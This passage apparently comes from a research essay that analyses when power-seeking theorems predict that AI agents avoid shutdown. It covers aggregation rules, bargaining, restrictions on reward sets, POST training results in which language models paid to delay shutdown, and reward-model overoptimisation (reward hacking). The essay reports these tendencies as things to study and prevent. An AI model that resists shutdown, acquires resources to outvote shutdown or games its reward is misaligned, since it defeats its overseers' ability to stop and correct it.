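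Now suppose the agent votes first on whether to shut down and later, at the hub, between x and y, with every vote taking later results into account. At the hub, x would beat y, so the first vote is between off and x, and off wins. If the cycle is reversed, y wins at the hub, but off then beats y in the first vote. By direct calculation, the agent shuts down in all six joint permutations.

The theorem doesn't cover this procedure because the result depends on each outcome's place in the voting order as well as on the rewards. x and y face each other first, so Off has to beat only the winner. A single ballot over all three outcomes would restore the symmetry.

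Cycles are rare enough that the overall effect is small. Three independent random rankings of three outcomes produce a cycle one time in 18. Otherwise, one outcome beats both others and wins under either procedure. The chance of shutdown is (17/18)/3 + 1/18 = 10/27, or 37%, compared with 33% for a symmetric rule.

### Making shutdown the default

A default option breaks the symmetry much more strongly. Suppose the agent shuts down unless some other outcome is better under every reward function. With (10, 5, 0) and (0, 5, 10), no outcome is better than any other under both functions, so the agent shuts down in all six joint permutations, whereas under the worst-case rule it survived in four.

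The proof fails because *off* remains the default even when a swap gives its rewards to *x*.

For random rewards the effect has an exact size. Take two reward functions, each of which assigns independent draws from a continuous distribution to off and to m alternatives. The two functions are also independent of each other. The probability that the agent stays off follows in three steps:

- Under the first function, the number j of alternatives that are better than off is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 and so on up to m. Each has probability 1/(m + 1).
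- The agent stays off if none of these j alternatives is also better under the second function. Off must then have the highest reward among j + 1 outcomes, which has probability 1/(j + 1).
- Averaging over j gives (1/(m + 1)) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/(m + 1)).

The sum in the last step is the harmonic number H(m + 1), so the probability of staying off is H(m + 1)/(m + 1). With two alternatives, it is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3 = 11/18, or 61%.

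The same reasoning extends to more reward functions. Once the first function reduces the candidates to j alternatives, the problem for the remaining functions is the same, with j in place of m. The table shows the results.

| Alternatives to shutdown | Any symmetric rule | Default, 2 functions | Default, 3 functions | Default, 10 functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 61% | 79% | 99.8% |
| 4 | 20% | 46% | 67% | 99.6% |
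| 10 | 9% | 27% | 49% | 99.1% |

With more alternatives, the agent is more likely to have one that beats shutdown under both reward functions. With two reward functions and 100 alternatives, it stays shut down only 5% of the time. Adding independent reward functions makes leaving shutdown less likely, and this effect is much larger. A given alternative beats shutdown under all k functions with probability 1/2^k, so with m alternatives the chance of leaving is at most m/2^k. With ten functions, the agent needs at least 512 alternatives before it is as likely to leave as to stay.

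This protection comes from requiring unanimity. If the agent instead leaves shutdown whenever some alternative is better under two of three reward functions, it stays off only if off beats both x and y by a majority. The probability of this is 17/54, or 31%, slightly less than under a symmetric rule.

Allowing lotteries weakens the default a little. Suppose off is worth 4 under both functions, x is worth 10 under the first and 0 under the second, and y is worth 0 and 10. Neither x nor y beats off under both functions, but a coin toss between them does, because its expected reward is 5 under each. To estimate how often this matters, suppose that the rewards are independent draws from one normal distribution. If each outcome is plotted as a point whose coordinates are its two rewards, the three points form a triangle. No lottery beats off under both functions exactly when off is the best outcome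 under some weighted average of the functions. As the weight shifts from one function to the other, the best corner changes once for each side of the triangle that faces up and to the right. Each side does so with probability 1/4, so an average of 1 + 3/4 corners are best under some weighting. Off is one of them with probability 1.75/3 = 7/12, or 58%, compared with 61% without lotteries.

The default can just as easily make shutdown less likely. If the rule made x the default, the agent would leave x with probability 7/18 and would choose off in half of those cases, so the chance of shutdown would be 7/36, or about 19%.

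### Bargaining and the disagreement point

Philosophers have studied similar rules as a way to act under moral uncertainty, with ethical theories in the place of reward functions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat the theories as parties to a negotiation and apply the Nash bargaining solution. For theories with credences p₁ to pₙ, it picks the option a that maximises

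(u₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × ... × (uₙ(a) − dₙ)^pₙ

where uᵢ(a) is the value of a under theory i, and dᵢ is the value under that theory of the disagreement point, which is what happens without a deal. Only options at least as good as the disagreement point under every theory are eligible.

Unlike averaging, this method doesn't depend on units. Doubling one theory's values multiplies every option's product by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) list this as one of four conditions that together single out the symmetric Nash solution. The other three are that no available option is better than the chosen one for one party without being worse for another, that identical parties do equally well, and that removing an option that wouldn't have been chosen doesn't change the outcome.

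In an ordinary negotiation, the disagreement point is what happens if talks fail. Theories don't literally negotiate, so someone has to choose a disagreement point for them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss three candidates. One gives each theory the lowest value it could get from the available options. Another is the "random dictator", which picks one theory at random, with probability equal to its credence, and follows it. The last is a fixed outcome, such as doing nothing.

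The following table applies these to the reward functions (10, 6, 0) and (0, 6, 10) with equal weights. It counts, by direct calculation, the joint permutations in which the bargain leads to shutdown, and adds a fixed outcome in which the agent keeps running.

| Disagreement point | Shuts down in |
|---|---|
| Each function's lowest available reward | 2 of 6 |
| Random dictator | 2 of 6 |
| Shutdown | 6 of 6 |
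| Survive and settle in y | 0 of 6 |

The worst-case rule, which compares the lowest rewards, and the random-dictator rule depend only on the lists of expected utilities, so the extended theorem applies to both. The agent then picks the compromise worth 6 under each function, which is a surviving outcome in four arrangements. With a fixed disagreement point, no alternative or lottery is at least as good under both functions, so the agent stays where the rule starts it.

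Even a symmetric disagreement point can still produce odd results. Suppose the agent could also reach an outcome worth (−90, 0). The lowest available rewards fall from (0, 0) to (−90, 0), so the product becomes 96 × 6 = 576 for the compromise and 90 × 10 = 900 for the outcome worth (0, 10). The bargain switches to (0, 10) because of an option that is never worth choosing. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss this sensitivity and suggest taking the lowest values only over options that no other option improves on for every theory, which restores the compromise in this example.

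### Moral parliaments

A related proposal replaces the formula with an imagined parliament. Bostrom (2009) sketched the idea as a metaphor that seemed to point in the right direction. In Newberry and Ord's version, each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in it, and the delegates negotiate before they vote.

Newberry and Ord favour proportional chances voting, in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. Every vote then matters, so even a large majority has a reason to offer concessions to a small minority. To avoid sometimes acting on a fringe view, they suggest that the delegates negotiate as if a lottery would decide the matter, but that the option with the most votes then wins.

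In their example, a diner chooses between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence in a theory that counts only human welfare and therefore favours the pie. The other 60% is divided among theories that rule out pork. Only one of these, with 10% credence, also rules out clams and so leaves the curry as the only acceptable choice. But no delegate strongly objects to the curry, so the parliament plausibly orders it.

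Like the curry, shutdown could be few delegates' first choice but acceptable to all of them. Without negotiation, proportional chances voting amounts to choosing one theory at random, and if negotiations fail, the result is a lottery over the theories' favourite options. Neither procedure singles out shutdown. If the negotiations also depend only on the lists of expected utilities, the permutation count implies that the result is shutdown in at most about a third of the joint permutations of three outcomes, with each lottery counted by its probability of shutdown.

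Newberry and Ord also show that several other approaches are parliaments with different rules. Following the theory with the highest credence gives the largest party absolute power. Choosing the option most likely to be permissible is a form of approval voting, and maximising expected choiceworthiness is range voting, where delegates score the options and the highest total wins. When the scores and permissibility judgements depend only on the expected utilities of the options, the extended theorem covers all three.

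In an actual legislature, however, the existing law usually stands until a majority changes it. A moral parliament with the same rule would have a default, and the effect on shutdown would depend on the majority required. For three independent reward functions and two alternatives, the chance of staying off is 31% under simple majority and 79% under unanimity, according to the earlier calculations.

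### Why sharing makes it easier to leave the default

A rule that requires unanimity seems to give strong protection against power-seeking when each outcome is all or nothing, but the protection is much weaker when the agent can divide resources between goals.

Suppose that survival gives the agent a resource to spend on x and y. The first reward function equals 10 times the share spent on x, the second equals 10 times the share spent on y, and shutdown is worth 4 under both. Spending everything on x gives (10, 0), and spending everything on y gives (0, 10). Each of these is worse than shutdown under one of the reward functions. An even split gives (5, 5), which is better than shutdown under both, so the agent survives.

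In this example, a split must give each function a share of at least 4/10 to match shutdown. These shares add up to 8/10, so the remainder can make the split better than shutdown under both functions. If the agent had twice as much of the resource, a share of 2/10 for each function would be enough. Acquiring resources therefore makes unanimity easier to reach, and both functions assign a higher value to acquiring them even though they rank the uses differently. The same holds for larger sets. If ten reward functions each assign 1 to a different use, and all assign 0.05 to shutdown, no single use beats shutdown under all ten, but an equal split does, because it is worth 0.1 under each.

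Tarsney argues that power-seeking results are more likely to predict behaviour when agents have a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. There may be a further reason to expect this of agents that divide what they control among many goals, because an agent that controls almost everything has more to divide.

A goal that favours shutdown may then change the terms of the deal without preventing a deal. Suppose shutdown is worth 0 under the first function and 4 under the second, and let s be the share spent on x. With shutdown as the disagreement point and equal weights, Nash bargaining maximises 10s × (10(1 − s) − 4). The best share is s = 0.3, which yields 3 under the first function and 7 under the second. If shutdown were worth 0 under both, the deal would yield 5 under each. The deal shifts towards the second function because shutdown, the outcome if there is no deal, is worth more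 under it, but the agent survives in both cases.

When rewards are proportional to shares, an even split has the same expected values as a coin toss for the whole resource, so Nash bargaining ranks the two equally. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against the approach, since people who want to divide a charitable budget between two causes would rarely be just as happy to toss a coin. They tentatively conclude that bargaining is worse overall than at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness. With diminishing returns, an even split is better than a coin toss. For example, if a share s were worth 10√s, an even split would give each function about 7.1, while a coin toss would still give an expected 5.

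Combining decisions has a similar effect to dividing resources. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe someone who faces two choices, one that matters a great deal under the first theory and only slightly under the second, and one for which the reverse is true. If she bargains over each choice separately, the Nash solution is a fair coin toss for each. If she bargains over both together, she can settle each choice by the theory under which it matters more, which achieves 9 out of a possible 10 under both theories. A unanimity rule would accept the two proposals only as a package. A designer who relies on such a rule therefore has to decide how much the agent may bundle into one decision.

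Deals are harder to reach when the reward functions rank outcomes in opposite ways. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider a donor who is torn between a theory that favours more births and one that favours fewer. They set the disagreement point by spending each theory's share of the money as that theory recommends, so half goes to a fertility programme and half to contraception. If f, c and m are the fractions that go to fertility, contraception and malaria nets, the result is worth 10f − 10c + 3m under the first theory and −10f + 10c + 3m under the second. Both values are 0 at the disagreement point. Their product, 9m² − 100(f − c)², is highest when all the money goes to malaria nets, which gives a value of 3 under each theory.

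The deal requires something that has value under both theories. Without the nets, no division of the money would be worth more than 0 under both, so a shutdown worth even 1 under both would win unanimous support. A deal also can't be unanimously preferred to shutdown if one reward function gives shutdown its highest possible reward, because no deal can improve on shutdown under that function, however many resources the agent acquires.

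## Which assumptions about the set of reward functions break the tendency?

Under a unanimity rule with shutdown as the default, one reward function that ranks shutdown first is enough to keep an agent off. If every reward function in the set ranks shutdown first, the agent also shuts down under an average or worst-case rule. These results don't contradict the power-seeking theorems, which count only the reward functions their assumptions allow.

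### Swaps that leave the allowed set

In most of the examples so far, whenever a reward function was allowed, so were all its permutations. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* also covers sets of allowed reward functions, Θ, without this property. It counts only the part of each orbit inside Θ, and requires the swaps from shutdown to survival to keep reward functions inside Θ.

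The table shows what happens in the three-outcome world when only some arrangements of the rewards 10, 5 and 0 are allowed.

| Allowed arrangements | Survival is best in |
|---|---|
| All six | 4 of 6 |
| Only those where y has 0 | 1 of 2 |
| Only those where off has 10 | 0 of 2 |
| Only those where off has 5 or 0 | 4 of 4 |

When y always has reward 0, swapping the rewards of off and x gives another reward function in the set, but swapping those of off and y doesn't, so the guarantee falls from two-thirds to a half. When off always has reward 10, any swap that makes survival best must take the 10 away from off, so it gives a reward function outside the set.

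Only the reward functions that favour shutdown need partners, so allowing more of them can break the condition, but allowing more that favour survival never does.

For an agent with several reward functions, the condition applies to the whole collection, so applying the same permutation to every function in an allowed collection must produce another allowed collection. A designer can break this condition without ruling out any individual reward function. For example, requiring at least one function in every collection to rank shutdown first is enough to break the tendency under the unanimity rule. The requirement has much less effect under averaging, because the other functions can outweigh that one.

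Turner and colleagues require symmetries in the environment. The condition on Θ also requires a matching symmetry in the goals, which is a substantial assumption. Tarsney argues that results which depend on such assumptions about final goals give only limited support to the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals.

### What the reward functions have in common

Reward functions for the same system are likely to share features, such as a bonus that the designers add to all of them. Suppose that each function assigns independent uniform rewards between 0 and 1 to off, x and y, then adds the same bonus b to the reward for off. The following results are derived from this setup.

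With a single reward function, survival is best when the larger of the rewards of x and y exceeds z + b, where z is off's reward before the bonus. Both are below z + b with probability (z + b)², as long as z is less than 1 − b. If z is any higher, survival can't win. The chance that survival is best is therefore the integral of 1 − (z + b)² from z = 0 to z = 1 − b, which is

2/3 − b + b³/3

With b = 0.2, this is 47%, down from 67% without the bonus.

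If the agent averages 100 such functions, the bonus is still 0.2, but the mean of the uniform parts has a standard deviation of only 0.029. The difference between two of these means has a standard deviation of 0.041, so the mean for x must exceed the mean for off by almost five standard deviations to make up for the bonus. In the normal approximation, this happens for x or y in about one in a million cases.

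The effect of the bonus depends on how the agent uses its reward functions:

| How the agent chooses | Survives, no bonus | Survives, bonus of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Draws one function and learns it before acting | 67% | 47% |
| Draws one function and learns it after the first move | always | never |
| Averages 10 functions | 67% | about 10% |
| Averages 100 functions | 67% | about one in a million |
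| Maximises the lowest of 100 rewards | 67% | less than one in a billion |

The late learner compares only expected values. The hub is worth 2/3 to it and the off state is worth 1/2 + b, so it switches abruptly from the hub to shutdown once b exceeds 1/6. The worst-case agent is very unlikely to avoid shutdown because an outcome would need a reward above 0.2 under all 100 functions to beat the off state, and the lowest of 100 uniform rewards is usually about 0.01.

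Averaging reward functions shrinks only the parts that vary independently, so the ratio of the shared part to the independent parts grows in proportion to the square root of the number of functions.

Averaging would likewise amplify a shared bonus for resources. If the bonus of b = 0.2 goes to x and y instead of off, survival is best under a single reward function with probability 1 − (1 − b)³/3, or 83%. Under the average of 100 such functions, shutdown is best in less than one case in a million. The safety of an agent that averages many reward functions therefore depends on what those functions have in common.

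The theorem still holds for the orbit, because a joint permutation moves the bonus along with the other rewards. The bonus is on `off` in a third of the permutations and on `x` or `y` in the rest. The tendency disappears because the designers always put the bonus on `off`, which rules out the other permutations.

Such an agent would do work only if the designers made the bonus depend on whether someone had asked it to stop, which would require the states to record the request.

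### Rewards built from features

Designers usually reward features of the state, such as points scored or resources collected, rather than choosing a separate reward for each state. This limits which permutations are possible.

In an example from Turner, an agent that goes left can settle in one of two places, and one that goes right can settle in one of three. There is a triangle on the left, and a circle and a star on the right. If every place can have its own reward, the theorem guarantees that at least half of the permutations favour going right. If the reward instead depends only on the shape under the agent, with one coefficient for each shape, the comparison is between one shape on the left and two on the right. Two-thirds of the permutations of any coefficient vector then favour going right or leave the agent indifferent.

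Features strengthened the guarantee here, but they can also weaken it. If the reward function does not distinguish the circle from the star, each side has one distinct option and the share falls to a half. Even 1,000 surviving outcomes count as one option if the only features are "on" and "off", because swapping the two coefficients swaps the rewards for survival and shutdown.

The general condition is easy to write down for rewards that are weighted sums of features. Let F be a table with one row for each state and one column for each feature, and let α be the list of coefficients, so that the rewards are Fα. Suppose that a swap φ of states has the same effect on the table as some permutation ψ of features, so that φF = Fψ. Then

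φ(Fα) = F(ψα)

and swapping the states gives another reward function built from the same features. If no such ψ exists, the swapped rewards may not correspond to any permutation of the coefficients.

Turner also gives a case where this fails. The features are the agent's coordinates on a grid. Going left leads to (−1, 0) and then (−1, −1), and going right leads to (1, 0) and then (1, 1). Whichever order the coefficients are in, the agent goes right if they are 2 and 1, and left if they are −2 and −1. Permuting the coefficients never changes the direction, because it can't change their signs.

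Signs matter in the same way when a game rewards an agent for the resources it holds at the end, with a coefficient for each resource. If any coefficient is positive, the agent has a reason to stay alive and collect that resource. If all of them are negative, it throws its resources away and then doesn't care whether it loses. In such cases, the agent's likely behaviour depends on which signs the designers are likely to choose, and counting permutations doesn't help predict it.

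Averaging reward functions doesn't remove these limits. The mean of Fα₁ to Fαₙ is F times the mean of the coefficients, so an agent that averages many reward functions built on the same features still can't distinguish outcomes with the same feature values.

### Utilities over whole histories

A much larger set of goals can also remove the tendency. A utility function could assign a separate number to every complete history of the agent's actions and observations, instead of adding up rewards for states.

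In a simple example, an agent presses one of two buttons at each of three steps. On the first step, one button shuts the agent down and the other keeps it running. While it runs, each later press lights a red or a green lamp. After shutdown, the agent can still press the buttons, but the lamps stay dark. The table, calculated for this example, shows how the count depends on what the utility function can take into account.

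| What utility can depend on | Possibilities after shutdown | Possibilities after survival | Share of permutations where survival is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| All presses and observations | 4 | 4 | 1/2 |
| The last observation only | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| All observations, but no presses | 1 | 4 | 4/5 |

If presses count as part of a history, the agent has as many possible histories after shutdown as after survival. Swapping the two groups' utilities reverses the agent's first choice, so if all the utilities are different, exactly half of their permutations favour shutdown and half favour survival. The same is true of any two first actions in a deterministic environment with a fixed number of steps and the same actions available at every step. Turner concludes that an agent with a random utility function of this kind would appear to twitch at random.

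Leaving out the presses restores the tendency and makes it stronger than it is for state rewards. In Turner's larger example, an agent flips one pixel of a 100-by-100 image at each of 50 steps, and one of the possible first flips ends the agent's influence over the image. After that flip, only one sequence of images is possible, compared with about 10^196 after any other first flip.

One reply is that the balance arises only because the agent might care which disconnected buttons it presses after shutdown. This is an odd kind of goal, whereas the goals people worry about concern what happens in the world. Another reply is that every possible behaviour is optimal for some utility function over histories, namely one that gives 1 to the history it produces and 0 to all others. The lack of a tendency in such a broad class is therefore weak evidence about agents that pursue recognisable goals.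 Both replies seem right, but they make the argument depend on what kinds of goals agents acquire, since having a utility function isn't enough to produce the tendency.

Some goals that refer to actions are ordinary, such as not disabling a switch that someone is trying to use. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a theorem about an agent that can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone or prevent anyone from pressing it. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen when nobody presses the button, it prevents the pressing. One of the theorem's six assumptions excludes goals that refer to these actions, because it requires the agent to be indifferent between histories that differ only in which of them it chose.

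Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the assumption is implausible once a person has asked the agent to stop. He compares the agent to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. An agent that cares about people's wishes could likewise prefer a history in which it obeys a request to one in which it refuses. This shows that a set of reward functions can include some that favor deference, if histories record requests and responses, but it doesn't show that training will produce such preferences. Thorstad claims that people who expect agents to resist shutdown still have to argue that the agents will lack these preferences.

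### Goals that training leaves open

Training might rule out many of the permutations. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask which ones remain. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the trained agent's action is optimal in every state it visited during training. They assume that the agent is equally likely to learn any of these reward functions.

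Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were both compatible with everything the agent did. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Training doesn't determine the rewards of states the agent never visited, so Krakovna and Kramar treat those rewards as freely permutable. They consider an agent that enters a new state and can either shut down or continue. The agent can't reach any training state from there, and all rewards are zero or more. Shutting down leads to a final state that gives its reward only once, while the other actions lead to states the agent can revisit indefinitely.

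Let V be the expected number of discounted visits to one such state x, under a policy that keeps returning to it. With a high enough discount rate, V is greater than 1. If shutdown is optimal, r(off) ≥ V × r(x), so off has a higher reward than x (ignoring the case where both are 0). Now swap the two rewards. Continuing is worth at least V × r(off), and shutdown is worth only r(x). Since

V × r(off) > r(off) > r(x)

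shutdown is no longer optimal. Each state with V above 1 provides a different swap. With n of them, at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals in each orbit make the agent avoid shutdown, or 90% if n is 9.

The number n depends on how patient the agent is. A state that the agent reaches on step 30 and never leaves has V = γ^29/(1 − γ). This is 0.47 at γ = 0.9, so the state doesn't count, but it is about 75 at γ = 0.99.

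The result depends heavily on shutdown giving reward only once and on rewards not being negative. If γ is 0.9 and the agent can either shut down or move to a single state and stay there, direct calculation gives V = 10.

- If both rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, shutdown is best only when off's reward is more than ten times the other, which happens 5% of the time.
- If they are uniform between −1 and 1, shutdown is best half the time.
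- If off has −1 and the other state has −0.5, shutdown is best both before and after the swap, because staying on means paying a penalty again and again.

A positive average reward therefore acts like a shared bonus for staying on, and averaging many reward functions strengthens its effect. The mean of 100 rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 is close to 0.5 for every state. Shutdown is then worth about 0.5 and continuing about 5, so an agent that averages 100 such reward functions almost never shuts down.

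If off gave its reward at every step, as in the earlier examples, swapping that reward with the reward of a state further away could leave shutdown as the best option. For example, if γ = 0.9, off has a reward of 1, and the agent reaches a state with a reward of 0.95 on the second step and stays there, then shutdown is worth 10 and continuing is worth 8.55. After the swap, shutdown is worth 9.5 and continuing is worth 9, so shutdown is still best.

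The claim that unvisited states can exchange rewards freely also needs an assumption that Krakovna and Kramar don't list. Suppose the agent always turned left at a junction during training, and turning right leads to a room it never entered. Moving a very high reward into that room would make turning right optimal, so the new reward function would conflict with the agent's training behaviour. The swapped states must therefore be unreachable from the training states, or "compatible" must mean only that the agent's behaviour was better than the alternatives it tried.

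Thorstad mainly objects to the assumption that all compatible goals are equally likely. He imagines someone who comes across an unattended pet albino snake for the first time. Under this assumption, that person would be no more likely to walk away than to steal it, and even less likely to walk away if there were more things to do with the snake. But people apply their experience with other animals and other people's property to the new case. Thorstad argues that current AI models also learn general features, so one that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one.

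This is a strong objection to using n/(n + 1) as a forecast. If an agent's reward for a new state depends on features it learned in training, the rewards of new states can't be permuted freely. But the feature that carries over might not be the one the designers wanted. The CoinRun agent, for example, generalised from the end of the level. Krakovna and Kramar present random choice as a simplifying assumption and call for work on how likely it is to hold.

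In their model, the tendency may also break if the agent experiences shutdown during training. Training then constrains the reward of the shutdown state, so the swaps in the proof may produce reward functions outside the compatible set. Thorstad thinks it sensible to include many shutdown requests in training, but points out that the theorem is no evidence that ordinary training includes too few.

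### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Thornley's proposed restriction, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), directly blocks the crucial swap. A trajectory is everything that happens to an agent up to its shutdown. Under POST, the agent can prefer one trajectory to another only if both end at the same time. When it can choose between different lengths, it picks one at random and then does as well as it can within that length.

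In the three-outcome world, off is a short trajectory and x and y are long ones. With rewards of (10, 5, 0) for off, x and y, a POST agent might choose off or x with equal probability. Swapping the rewards of off and x to get (5, 10, 0) doesn't change those probabilities. Permuting the rewards can change which long outcome the agent would choose, but not its chance of shutting down. No single reward function can represent these preferences, because it would assign numbers to off and x that the agent could compare.

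Random choice doesn't by itself make early shutdown likely. If an agent can shut down after any of ten steps and chooses evenly among them, it picks the earliest only 10% of the time. The proposal therefore also relies on Neutrality, a condition Thornley derives from POST and additional assumptions. A neutral agent never accepts a worse result at some trajectory lengths, with no better result at any other, to change the probabilities of the lengths. This resembles a unanimity rule with lengths in place of reward functions. If resisting shutdown takes effort that would otherwise go into the task, a neutral agent won't resist. Neutrality doesn't determine what the agent does when resisting takes no such effort.

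Thornley et al. first trained simple agents this way in small grid worlds (*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*). The agent faces the same situation many times, and each time it chooses a given length, its reward for choosing that length again shrinks. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural-network agents and language models (*Towards Shutdownable Agents*).

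In their grid worlds, agents collect coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. Ordinary agents always chose to run for the same length of time before shutdown in a given world, while agents trained with the new reward varied their choice. In unfamiliar worlds, the new agents also collected 11% or 17% more of the coins available at their chosen length, depending on the training algorithm. The researchers suspect that choosing randomly helped prevent overfitting.

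The language models were trained only on choices between guaranteed outcomes, so the harder test was whether they would spend effort to make a later shutdown more likely. In one question, the model has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, with a task score of 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, with a score of 9. It can spend effort to change these chances to 25% and 75%, but this lowers the scores to 1 and 7. The expected score rises from 5.1 to 5.5, so a model that maximises expected score would spend the effort. A neutral model would not, because its score would be lower whether shutdown came early or late.

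The table compares same-length training with ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions, using results from the version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* corrected on 7 October 2026. In the small-gain test, paying raises the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points.

| Model | Pays, ordinary training | Pays, same-length training | Small gain, ordinary | Small gain, same-length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
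| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

Same-length training made every model pay less often, but all four still paid about two-thirds of the time or more in the main test, whereas a fully neutral model would never pay. The models had learned the behaviour they were trained on much better, varying their choice of length and almost always picking the better result within the chosen length.

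Added randomness alone doesn't seem to explain the reduction. The trained models still took the action in at least 95% of answers when it improved the score at some length without lowering it at another, and in at most 8% when it lowered both the expected score and the score at each length. In the small-gain test, two models also fell below 50%, which randomness alone wouldn't cause.

An earlier version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reported a much larger effect in two smaller models. In one of them, paying was the most likely answer to 59% of the questions before training and 1% afterwards. The researchers later found that the order of the options had partly caused some of their results. They repeated the tests with larger models, shuffled the options and let the models reason before answering.

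Thorstad argues that POST imposes a high "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance in exchange for safety. Longer trajectories are often better because they give the agent more time to do useful work, but a POST agent ignores this. Thorstad compares the agent to someone who decides not to pay their taxes because they think they will be better off keeping the money whether or not they go to jail. That person ignores how not paying affects their chance of going to jail, just as the agent ignores how its choice affects how long it runs.

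For example, if a short run yields 1 coin and a long run yields 9, an agent that chooses evenly collects 5 on average and an ordinary agent collects 9. The loss in coins grows without limit as the long run becomes more valuable, but with two lengths and an even choice it never exceeds half of the best total. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness doesn't capture this loss, because it compares the agent only with the best result for the length it chose. Thornley argues that the loss would be smaller in real use, where an agent usually can't tell exactly when it will be shut down and so can work well for every possible length. The researchers haven't tested this yet.

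Another objection is that a POST agent might create other agents to continue its work. POST allows this if it improves the result at every trajectory length. In a reply published with *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, POST's defenders say that exact copies would also be neutral, and that the agent would have no reason to spend extra resources hiding them. They add that the agent would struggle to build capable agents that weren't neutral, because it would face its own alignment problem.

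For POST to be a useful safeguard, developers must also be able to instil it more reliably than good goals. Thornley expects this to be possible because the rule is simple and trajectory length is easy to observe, so developers can reward POST accurately. Cullen and colleagues plan to test this by comparing how well POST and other conditions carry over to unfamiliar situations.

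## Do trained reward models and policies meet the theorems' assumptions?

The power-seeking theorems assume a known reward function and an agent that chooses according to it. Developers of language models usually have neither, because they learn their reward functions from data, and training produces a neural network whose goals, if it has any, nobody wrote down.

Learned reward functions resemble one another far more than the independent draws in the earlier examples do, so averaging them weakens the incentive to survive much less than the earlier calculations suggest. It is less clear whether trained policies meet the theorems' assumptions, because a direct test would require retraining an agent on many permutations of its reward function.

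### Reward models and ensembles

A reward model is usually a language model adapted to output a score. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and training pushes the preferred response's score above the other's. In the standard formula, people prefer response a to response b with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where r is the score and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability.

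Developers then try to get high-scoring responses from a second language model, the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses and the developers keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, they use the scores to train the policy, usually with a penalty (the KL penalty) for moving far from the initial model. Both methods can lead to overoptimisation, a form of reward hacking in which the score keeps rising while the quality of the responses falls. This happens because the methods find responses that the reward model overrates.

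One remedy is to train several reward models and combine their scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of doing so:

- the mean of the scores;
- the worst case, which is the lowest score;
- a variance penalty, which subtracts λ times the variance of the scores from their mean.

Suppose five reward models all give one response a score of 2. Four of them give another response a 1, and the fifth mistakenly gives it a 9. The mean rule picks the second response because its mean is higher, at 2.6. The rule that uses the lowest score gives the second response a 1, and the variance penalty with λ = 0.5 gives it about −2.5, because its variance is 10.24. The first response scores 2 under both of these rules, so both pick it.

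All three rules combine the scores separately for each response, so each one turns the ensemble into a single reward function. If the same permutation applies to every member, it also applies to the combined scores. The single-goal theorems therefore cover all three rules when the environment has the right symmetry. (This is a derivation.)

Taking the lowest score for each outcome is different from applying the worst-case rule to lotteries. Suppose two reward functions assign (10, 4, 0) and (0, 4, 10) to the outcomes off, x and y. An agent that maximises its lowest expected reward tosses a coin between off and y. Taking the lowest score for each outcome gives the single reward function (0, 4, 0), and an agent that optimises it chooses x.

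### Early experiments with ensembles

Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters, in place of human judges, to label pairs of responses. They then trained much smaller reward models on the labels, sometimes after flipping 25% of them to imitate human disagreement. Each ensemble had five of these smaller models, which differed only in the random initial weights of the layer that outputs the score and in the order of the training data.

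With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 responses, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models improved final quality over a single reward model by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. The worst-case rule and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation on their own and prevented it when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large to prevent overoptimisation, and that penalty noticeably reduced performance.

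These ensembles all started from the same pretrained model, and the labels came from another model. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested whether more varied members would help on data labelled by people. They pretrained five models from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size.

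The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they often disagreed about which response was best, especially if they came from different pretraining runs. When the largest models picked the best of 64 summaries, two models from the same run agreed 43% of the time and two from different runs agreed 26%.

This variety made the ensembles somewhat better. According to a larger reward model, the summaries chosen by a single large model beat the starting policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. The win rate was 87.3% for the mean of five models from one pretraining run and 90% for the mean of five from different runs.

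But all the members of the ensemble shared some errors. Reinforcement learning against the ensemble raised the share of a chat assistant's answers that contained lists to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. It doubled the length of summaries in one task. In another, which rewarded factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy produces outputs far from the training data, where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way.

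The two experiments are relevant to the theorems only because they measure how similar separately trained reward functions are. Neither measures power-seeking. The policies wrote text and had no way to avoid shutdown or acquire resources, and an unnecessarily long summary doesn't give a model more options later.

### Shared errors in recent models

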